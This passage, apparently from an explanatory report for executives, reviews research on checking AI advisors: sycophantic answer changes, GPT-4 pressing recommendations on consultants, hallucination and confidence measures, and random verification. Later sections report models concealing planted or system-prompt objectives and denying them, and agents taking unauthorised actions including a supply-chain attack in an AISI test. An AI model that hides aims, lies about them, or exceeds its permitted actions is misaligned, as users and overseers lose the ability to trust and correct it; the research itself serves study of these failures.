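| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1% / 23% | +2.5 points | 8% / 35% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54% / 9% | −33 points | 23% / 16% | −9.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 7% / 14% | +0.5 points | 71% / 16% | −41 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8% / 9% | +3 points | 19% / 14% | +2 points |

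GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same accuracy but reacted to challenges in opposite ways. Mild doubt made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers, while Claude rarely changed its own. When flatly contradicted, Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers and GPT-5.2 only 23%. An executive who had learned how to challenge one model would therefore be wrong to use the same approach with the other.

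The break-even rule explains two seemingly odd results. When told it was wrong, Gemini 3 Pro corrected errors at four times the rate at which it abandoned right answers, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to correct. Its initial accuracy was 84.5%, just above its break-even point of 81%. Llama 4 Scout abandoned right answers at a higher rate than it corrected errors, yet it gained accuracy because most of its first answers were wrong.

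These numbers need some care because Saadat and Nemzer don't report how long the replies could be, which mattered a great deal in Lee's experiments. They also scored every second answer as right or wrong, so a reply that withdrew an answer without offering another presumably counted as wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil found that between half and nearly all such replies, depending on the model, were reactions to the wording of the challenge. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might answer that it has no friends. Newer models have since replaced all four in the table.

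A newer experiment suggests that some of the changes would have happened without a challenge. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on spatial and physical reasoning about images. As a control, the researchers asked for a final answer a second time without showing the model anything new. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.79% of its right answers when asked again, while the rates for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were indistinguishable from zero. If a challenge led GPT-5.6 Sol to abandon 15% of its right answers on such tasks, only about two percentage points would be a reaction to the challenge. Most experiments on sycophancy don't subtract this baseline, and an executive who asks only once can't subtract it either.

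Wording can mislead researchers too. In their September paper, Aamir and Bin Adil found that an emotional complaint swayed their small Llama model far more than plain doubt did. They had used only one sentence for each kind of challenge, and the difference disappeared when they used five versions of each.

### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

A model challenged on an exam question can concede by naming another short answer, but business advice comes with pages of argument. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned that kind of advice. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and the model's replies. In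 many of the prompts, the consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, or pointed out inconsistencies.

The researchers found that GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation, and to do so more strongly the more the consultants pressed. They describe three stages. At first, the model added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and openness, but didn't change the conclusion. If the doubts continued, it combined more and more kinds of appeal, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article for managers, warns that large amounts of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override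 their expert judgment.

To code the replies, the researchers sorted the model's tactics into Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

- Ethos, or credibility: the model apologised for an error while treating it as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying financial data.
- Logos, or logic: it made comparisons, cited precise-looking figures, and reframed its analysis so that it still supported the original conclusion.
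- Pathos, or emotion: it echoed the consultant's language, told the consultant that an objection was correct, and wrote "we" as if the two were partners.

This coding records how the model argued, and an honest analyst would use some of the same tactics. Someone who asks for a justification wants to see the calculations. Those calculations are a problem only if they are wrong or irrelevant, or if they obscure the objection, and counting tactics doesn't show whether any of this happened.

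Published accounts disagree about the number of participants. Walsh reports that 72 employees tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to a study of 244 consultants. Perhaps 244 people worked with the model and 72 of them challenged it, but neither Walsh nor the published abstract of Stackpole's article explains the difference. The 4,339 prompts average about 60 per person for 72 people and about 18 for 244, so the discrepancy affects estimates of how intense the questioning was.

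Downes (2026), a researcher in online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may have no single correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and that a language model imitates how people respond when told to validate their answers. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, so the researchers evidently had a right answer in mind. But a choice between clothing brands leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than a sum does, and if GPT-4's choice was defensible, it was not wrong to defend it.

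A bigger problem is that Walsh describes no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 was reacting to doubt or would have produced as much material for anyone who asked for more detail. A suitable comparison would have had some consultants ask neutral follow-up questions about the same recommendation. There may also be a selection effect, since a consultant who gets a satisfactory correction has no reason to keep challenging the model. The longest arguments will therefore tend to be those in which the model did not give way. Walsh gives no figure for how often it gave way.

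The study is therefore good evidence that a model can respond to questioning by arguing harder and harder for its answer, and that the person asking may find this hard to resist. An executive can't use it to estimate how often a current model would do so. The researchers recommend training employees to recognise the tactics, checking facts outside the chat, and using other models as critics.

### How a model can be both too yielding and too stubborn

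In the exam experiments, models gave in too easily, while the consultants met one that wouldn't give in. A single model can fail in both ways. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers and failed to correct 91% of its wrong ones. It may have replaced some of those wrong answers with other wrong ones, which isn't exactly stubbornness but doesn't help the user either.

The task and the wording of the challenge also matter. A model that has written a long business case has plenty of material for another argument. Asking it to justify its choice invites that argument, while telling it "You are wrong!" invites an apology.

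The tone of a reply can also differ from its substance. Lee found that one of his models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", even though it kept about four fifths of its right answers. GPT-4 likewise apologised to the consultants but stood by its recommendation. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for information that included a false statement. In 29.4% of replies, the models mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first. An experiment with 300 people suggests that such replies may leave the misconception in place. So if the chief executive objects to something the advisor got right, she may think it agreed with her. She would do better to ignore the apologies and compare the recommendation before and after her objection.

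Making a model firmer can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from caving, in a version of the test where it had to answer at once. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. With short replies, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Users need a model that changes its wrong answers and keeps its right ones, which requires some ability to tell them apart. The models had this ability to a degree, but even with room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

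### What a change of answer is worth

If the advisor changes its recommendation after "are you sure?", it may have corrected an error or made one. Which is more likely depends on rates the chief executive probably doesn't know. In Lee's experiment with long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right ones to wrong, so 62% of these changes were improvements. After the same question, GPT-5.2 corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 72 right ones to wrong, so 92% of these changes were for the worse.

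An unchanged recommendation is no easier to interpret. Qwen3-4B kept about 570 right answers and was still wrong on 193 questions, so an unchanged answer was right at least 75% of the time, a modest improvement on the original 66%. GPT-5.2 kept 61 right answers and was still wrong on another 61 questions. If it repeated those wrong answers, an unchanged answer had a 50% chance of being right, which is lower than its accuracy before the challenge.

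Challenging an answer again may not settle whether it is right. In *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, Kelley describes a University of Arizona test of seven older models in long conversations. Four corrected every error when given a second chance, but some models swung back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the final answer from such a model depends partly on when the user stops asking.

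A challenge that contains a specific fact works quite differently. Tran separated what users do, such as doubting or agreeing, from the information they supply. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the 81 errors that remained after re-asking, depending on the phrasing. He also gave the model one sentence retrieved from a collection of documents. This corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 16% when it didn't.

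Correcting a model by giving it the answer achieves little, and Tran found that models often adopted a plausible wrong answer when he supplied one. A retrieved sentence that lacked the answer led models to abandon up to 70% of their right answers. These were open models giving short factual answers, and a stronger advisor might judge such input better, but the chief executive can't assume that it has checked what she tells it.

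Suppose she phones the logistics firm's largest customer and then writes, "The largest customer is leaving in March. What does that do to the recommendation?" The advisor can now recalculate revenue, reconsider the price, and perhaps advise against the purchase. She knows from the call that the customer is leaving. A changed recommendation doesn't confirm it, since the advisor might have responded the same way to a rumour.

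In the version where the advisor secretly favours a software supplier, she has no such fact to offer. Asking "Are you sure?" would at most lead the advisor to recheck assumptions that are already sound.

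## Asking for confidence, sources and details that can be checked

The chief executive telephoned the largest customer and learned that it was leaving. She could check this because the advisor had stated a specific assumption. She doesn't have time to check all twenty assumptions, so she might instead ask the advisor how confident it is in each one and where it comes from, then look into the weakest. That only works if the advisor answers differently about the assumptions it made up than about the others.

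### Why a guess sounds like knowledge

Developers' tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and when a test asks for a date, only a specific answer can earn the point. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". When they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong title and a wrong year. DeepSeek's answer placed the work at Harvard in 2005, four years too late.

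Human raters can also reward a model for sounding sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings guide post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Even WildBench, which tests models on real users' chats and gives partial credit, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains minor made-up details.

A human consultant who couldn't remember when a contract expired would probably hesitate or promise to look it up. An AI advisor can write "the contract runs to March 2029" in the same tone whether it found the date in the contract or made it up.

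### How often leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed a test of this habit, which they describe in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health, each with one short, exact answer. The model has no documents or search tool. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

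incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and from its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test without the questions that had become too easy. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

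| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The rate leaves out every question that a model answers correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that it gets 59% of all the questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answers fewer questions correctly, 58%, but gets only 4% or 5% wrong.

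Fable has the higher net score because each wrong answer cancels only one right answer. Carbon would be slightly better for a user who loses about three times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one. An executive about to buy a company could easily be in that position.

Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so it got about half of all the questions wrong.

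The test omits much of what an advisor does. An advisor has less need to guess if it can read the logistics firm's contracts, but it may guess more often if nobody has told it to hold back. The test also counts lucky guesses as correct and includes no long recommendations that mix one invented figure with many sound ones.

Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% at first and 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model at maximum effort. OpenAI evidently measured something else, so an executive who hears any of these rates needs to ask what it is a percentage of.

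### Whether stated confidence is informative

The chief executive could ask the advisor to rate its confidence in each assumption from 0 to 100. But the advisor generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training text teaches a model how people talk about confidence, which is different from how often those people are right.

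Stated confidence is calibrated if the claims a model makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. A model that gives 90% for every answer, and gets 90% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user find the errors. The chief executive mostly needs discrimination, because she wants to know which assumptions to check first.

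Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on easy questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 99 trivia questions and give a confidence level for each answer. Each model got about 91% right. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These percentages are rough because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight.

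The confidence figures also depended on how the researchers worded the question. They kept the answers fixed and asked about confidence again with different wording, for example by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 100%. The confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line. An executive who checked every claim below 80% would therefore have checked a somewhat different set after a trivial change of wording.

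Trivia is a favourable test because the answers appear in many texts. Stated confidence is much less reliable when weaker models answer questions that are hard for them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16% to 29% of questions right on a difficult ten-option exam gave confidence figures 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small models, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Questions about a regional haulier may be closer to these cases than to trivia, even if the advisor is a far better model.

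Training can reduce this overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut the gap between average confidence and accuracy in a small Llama model from 52 percentage points to 4.5. A model's internal probabilities also indicate its uncertainty better than the confidence it states. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The model's internal probabilities for each option were the best calibrated. The share of repeated answers that agreed ranked second, hedging words such as "probably" ranked third, and the number that the model gave when asked ranked last. An executive usually sees only the last two, because many commercial products don't show the internal probabilities.

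Another drawback of hedging words is that readers disagree about what they mean. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers of several languages answers with varying degrees of hedging, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the model seemed to have. English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide, and some readers' ranges for the same wording did not overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful wordings as more confident than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers read the firmest wordings as less confident. If the advisor writes that the customer "will probably renew", the chief executive and her finance director may infer different odds.

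*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that researchers need to measure how far people rely on what a model tells them, as well as how well calibrated it is. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much even when it is accurate on average, and they recommend using stated confidence to decide what to verify. The chief executive could use low numbers to choose which assumptions to check first, without treating a high number as a reason to skip a check.

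### Asking again in a new conversation

She can also ask the advisor the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and compare the answers. New conversations are needed because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. She should also leave its earlier answers out of her question, because a sycophantic model might agree with them.

Asking the same question several times works well for catching details that a model makes up afresh each time, such as the three different birthdays that one model gave for Adam Kalai. If the advisor gives a contract's end date as March 2029, then June 2027, then December 2028, at least two of the dates are wrong, and all three are probably made up.

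Asking the same question again in new conversations works badly when a model keeps making the same mistake. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability r each time, the chance that three further answers all repeat it is r³, which is about 3% if r is 0.3 but 73% if r is 0.9. In the second case, three more conversations would usually reassure the user that the wrong answer was right.

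Meyer and colleagues found both kinds of error in their trivia experiment. They had each model answer every question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. One repeated error was a wrong claim about where ambulances originated. For both models, agreement between answers separated right from wrong less well than stated confidence did. Agreement scored 77% and 79%, compared with the 96% and 94% reported above for stated confidence on the same measure.

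This seems to contradict Terranova and colleagues, who ranked repeated answers above stated numbers, but they ranked by calibration, while Meyer and colleagues' comparison here is of discrimination. Three repetitions also allow only four possible scores, from no agreement to full agreement, so many right and wrong answers tie.

In the acquisition case, asking again would probably expose a contract date the advisor had invented. It would not expose an assumption about the largest customer taken from last year's annual report, because the advisor would rely on the same report each time. It also would not expose a preference for the software supplier that comes from a line in the system prompt, because that line is present in every new conversation. Asking a different company's model removes some of these shared causes, but not all.

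### What a source adds before anyone opens it

Asking for sources is not enough to show that an AI advisor's answer is correct, because a model can make up a reference just as it makes up a date. Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government that contained fabricated references.

An unopened citation is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the advisor cites sources more often for true claims than for false ones. Suppose the chief executive thinks that a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and that the advisor, when asked, would cite a source for 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones. Seeing a citation should then raise her estimate only to 82%. If she opens the source and finds that it supports the claim, which would happen with 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, her estimate should rise from 80% to about 97%. These rates are invented, but nearly all the benefit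 comes from opening the source.

A citation is still worth asking for because it gives the user a source to check. The user can check "page 41 of the annual report gives driver turnover as 12%" in two minutes, but "industry data suggest that turnover among drivers is low" is hard to check because it names no source.

Opening the source can also fail to expose an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that checking a retrieved source doesn't establish that the source is correct. For example, the advisor might accurately cite last year's annual report on the largest customer's contract, even though the customer has since given notice.

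### When a question counts as evidence

Zhang and colleagues define precisely which checks should count towards accepting a claim. They start from interactive proofs, a subject in computer science that studies how a weak verifier can test the claims of a much more powerful prover without trusting it. The model is the prover and the user is the verifier. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, whatever the model answered.

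Asking a model "Are you sure?" or telling it to explain its reasoning does not have a known chance of exposing a false claim, because the model can defend the claim persuasively in either case. Zhang and colleagues consider questions that only ask for clarification useful for deciding what to check next, but give them no weight as evidence.

Their main example is a conference schedule that a model has drawn up and declared free of conflicts. The organiser can't recheck everything at once, so she follows a fixed procedure:

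1. Before questioning the model, she lists every requirement that the schedule has to meet, such as that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel.
2. In each round she draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the entries and times that bear on it.
3. She compares these with the original records. If they don't match, or the requirement isn't met, she rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, she increases a running evidence value, which starts at 1.
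5. She accepts the claim when the value reaches a threshold that she set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

The size of each increase depends on how likely the check was to expose a false claim. With J requirements, a schedule that has a conflict breaks at least one of them, so a random draw hits a broken requirement with a probability of at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with a probability of at least c, a false claim passes the round with a probability of at most

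p = 1 − c/J

After each pass, she multiplies the evidence value by 1/p. She sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20, to keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 5%.

The threshold works because, for a false claim, the evidence value can't grow on average. Each round multiplies it by 1/p with a probability of at most p, and otherwise reduces it to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This first bound holds for any strategy the model adopts, even if the model is dishonest or adjusts its answers to the organiser's earlier questions.

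The second bound concerns true claims. A true claim might fail a round because the model cites the wrong record or because the organiser misreads the right one. If the model responds adequately with a probability of at least a, and she checks correctly with a probability of at least c, the chance that she accepts a true claim after K rounds is at least

(a × c)^K

provided that K passes are enough to reach the threshold. (Zhang and colleagues let a and c vary between rounds, in which case one multiplies the separate values.) With a at 0.99 and c at 0.95, five rounds guarantee at least a 74% chance of accepting a true claim, but twenty rounds guarantee only 29%. The actual chance may be higher, since some slips do no harm, but every extra round gives a true claim another opportunity to fail. Tired reviewers make this worse, because a fixed amount of attention spread over more checks leaves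 less for each.

So a review can be too short to rule out false claims or too long to accept true ones reliably, and sometimes no length meets both targets. One of the paper's examples assumes a check that exposes a false claim 80% of the time and a reviewer who starts at 98.5% reliability and gets slightly worse each round. Any review of two to eleven checks then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%. But for a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of false acceptance to 5%, and the guarantee for true claims fails long before then.

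The number of checks is as high as 300 because the organiser draws from the full list every time and may draw the same requirement again. With that much time, she would do better to go through all 100 requirements twice. If her slips are independent, a single conflict would escape both readings only 1% of the time. Random checks are most useful when a reviewer has time for only a few, or when each check can detect an error anywhere in the work. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the second case from matrix multiplication, where a quick calculation with random numbers exposes a wrong product at least half the time, however large the matrices are, but few business claims have a check that good.

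The researchers have not tested the procedure on people. In their simulations, a second language model played the verifier, without a set list of questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions, it accepted unchanged 67% of the right first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its questioning no longer favoured true answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. An executive who questions an advisor about logistics could also lack the knowledge to check the answers.

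### Checking five of twenty assumptions

The chief executive can apply the same idea to the acquisition by testing the claim that all twenty assumptions hold. She numbers them, draws five at random without repeats, and checks those five outside the chat by reading contracts and calling people.

If one assumption is wrong, the chance that it isn't among the five is 15/20, so she misses it 75% of the time. If five are wrong, she misses them all only when every draw lands on one of the fifteen sound assumptions:

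15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16 ≈ 19%

More checks improve these odds quickly when there are several errors and slowly when there is only one:

| Wrong assumptions | Miss all with 5 checks | With 10 checks | With 15 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Checking five of the advisor's twenty assumptions is a reasonable test of whether it has been careless throughout, but a poor way to find one bad assumption. If each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 36%. Confirming five of them, which takes an afternoon of telephone calls, raises that chance only to 46% (0.95^15).

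These odds assume that a check always exposes a wrong assumption. If she draws the wrong assumption about the largest customer but only rereads the annual report, she will accept it. If her checks expose four out of five wrong assumptions, her chance of missing a single error rises from 75% to 80%.

She can also wrongly reject a sound assumption, perhaps because she misreads a table or speaks to someone with outdated information. If she does this in 5% of checks on sound assumptions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five checks, 40% with ten and 64% with all twenty. Rechecking any assumption that fails would remove many of these false alarms with little extra work. A confirmed failure shows that the list contains an error, but not that the acquisition is a bad idea. A small mistake about drivers' wages, for example, may change the price she should pay but not whether she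 should buy the company. If the advisor revises its recommendation, she has a new claim to test and needs to draw a new sample of assumptions.

The chief executive has to choose the sample herself, at random. If she asks the advisor which five assumptions to check, her chance of finding a single error may fall from 25% to zero. An advisor with something to hide could steer her to sound assumptions. An honest one might do so unintentionally by offering the five it can document best, which are least likely to include an assumption with no source. Her own picks wouldn't be random either, because she may prefer checks that are quick or concern parts of the business she already knows. She can draw from twenty numbered slips of paper or use a spreadsheet's random function, but she shouldn't ask the advisor for five random numbers, because it would then be choosing the sample.

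She also needs to finalise the list before she draws from it. Otherwise the advisor could reword an assumption once it knows she will check it, changing "the customer will renew" to "the customer has historically renewed". Unlike the conference organiser, who writes her own list from the schedule, she is using a list the advisor wrote, and she can't draw an assumption that the advisor left out. It would be sensible to have someone who knows the industry add to the list before she finalises it.

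She can still follow up her suspicions when she draws at random. Zhang and colleagues show that a reviewer can mix random checks with checks of her own choosing and still have a guarantee, although a weaker one, as long as she decides beforehand how often to draw at random. She might always check the largest customer, because the whole deal depends on it, and draw the other four at random from the remaining nineteen. She would then catch any error about the largest customer if her check was good, but would miss a single error elsewhere 79% of the time.

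Checking the list of twenty assumptions can't expose a preference for the software supplier, because that preference would distort the advisor's ranking of two companies, which isn't on the list. To check the ranking, she would have to add a claim such as "no rival firm meets our requirements at a lower price" and find out for herself which rivals exist.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

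The procedure needs claims that are true or false and that the chief executive can check before she has to decide. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgments and questions of preference from their guarantees. Several of the twenty assumptions are forecasts. She can look up today's fuel price and what suppliers charge for a fixed-price contract, but she can't check a three-year forecast of fuel prices until the three years have passed.

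Suppose eight of the twenty assumptions are forecasts, and one of the twenty is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Even if she checks the other twelve perfectly, she will miss the error 40% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because forecasts are wrong more often than statements about a signed contract. She can check what a forecast relies on, including the starting figures, the arithmetic and how well the same method predicted past prices, but the forecast could still be wrong even if all of that is right.

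Strategic judgments are even harder to check. Whether a retailer should own its lorries or hire them depends on how much risk its owners will accept and what else they could do with the money, so two competent boards could agree on every assumption and still decide differently.

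## Whether a model admits a hidden aim when asked

Checking assumptions can't reveal the advisor's preference for a software supplier, but the chief executive can ask the advisor directly, "Are you favouring anyone here?" If it says no, how much the answer can be trusted depends partly on where the preference came from.

An advisor's hidden preference for a supplier may have come from the operator. If the system prompt tells the advisor to prefer the supplier and keep quiet about it, the model is processing that instruction while it writes its denial. Or training may have taught the advisor an aim that it can report, so that its reasoning text mentions the supplier even though its answer doesn't. Training can also produce a bias that the model doesn't represent as an aim, which may be how models came to favour Google and Amazon services in programming tasks.

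*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a model lies if it denies an aim it was instructed to pursue, or a learned aim it can report. A model that denies a bias it has no information about is only mistaken, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag its answer. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

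### How researchers plant an aim

To measure how often models admit to a hidden aim, researchers need models they know have one. The simplest method is to write the aim into the system prompt. To study learned aims, researchers train a model to pursue one. Papers call this kind of model a "model organism".

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, promoting itself, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only praise to people who seem to work for Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictitious model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, then used a system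 prompt to tell each of these models that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked. Because a capable model with a hidden aim might conceal it better, the researchers trained them not to confess. An automated system searched for prompts that produced confessions, another model rewrote the replies to remove the revealing parts, and the researchers trained the test model on the rewritten versions. In a stricter variant, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and discouraged confession in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour.

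The researchers checked that each behaviour had survived by putting the model in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and having another model score the replies from 0 to 10. They measured the confession rate on 50 prompts the test model hadn't seen in training. The rate fell substantially, and most with the stricter variant.

The researchers trained these models to deny their behaviour, so the denials don't show that a commercial model with a hidden aim would also deny it. The experiment is more useful for finding out what an investigator can still learn from a model that denies its behaviour.

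### What direct questioning finds

Researchers first had people try this in "auditing games", where teams investigate a test model without knowing what its makers planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two from 2025. In one, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used in training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered its aim, but they had auditing tools as well as questions, so their success doesn't show that asking works. In the other, chatting with the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

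For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts for the test model and question it at length, then had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Using only these chat tools, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The models rarely confessed, so its successes came mostly from noticing the behaviour. Flattery and self-promotion are easy to notice because they appear in ordinary replies. The investigator rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, which appears only when the user seems to be one of them.

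The preference for the software supplier would be similarly hard to notice, because it affects the advice only when the advisor compares companies that use different software. The investigator also had two advantages over the chief executive: it was instructed to look for a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses.

Extra tools helped with some models. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another AI write many opening passages, which the test model continued as plain text instead of chat. Most of that gain came from models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

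*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the chief executive's problem. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a task from a user and a secret objective in its system prompt, with instructions to keep the objective confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, and its secret objective was to book only American Airlines, although those flights were far more expensive. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to one in any of the four tasks.

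The chief executive could ask a more general question, such as whether it would be wrong for an advisor to favour a supplier that pays the operator. But a model may not act on the judgment it states. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability in July. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examined why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. A model that does this might still say, if asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An advisor could condemn secret commissions and still favour the supplier.

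### Training a model to own up

Li and colleagues also tried to make the model more candid. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each in two training examples, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, none of which mentioned a secret objective.

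The retrained model then did the four tasks, with the same instructions to keep its objective secret. The researchers scored its admissions with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) with recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ordinary model scored 0 because its recall was zero. The retrained model scored 0.98 on average, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the conversations where it had none. It revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers gave it an innocent second objective to confess to instead.

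The training made the model more candid, but the model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before. An advisor retrained this way would presumably still favour the supplier, but would say so when asked.

Surprisingly, training models to admit wrong answers to factual questions carried over to secret objectives. But in every task the objective was written in the system prompt, where the model could read it, so the result doesn't show that the same training would reveal an aim the model had learned. An operator paid to promote a supplier has no reason to do this training, and the chief executive can't retrain a model she uses through the operator's product.

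OpenAI has tried a different approach, training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after its answer, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer, which removes one incentive to conceal a known fault. A confession can't reveal a bias that the model has no information about, and a customer would see it only if the product displayed it.

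### False confessions

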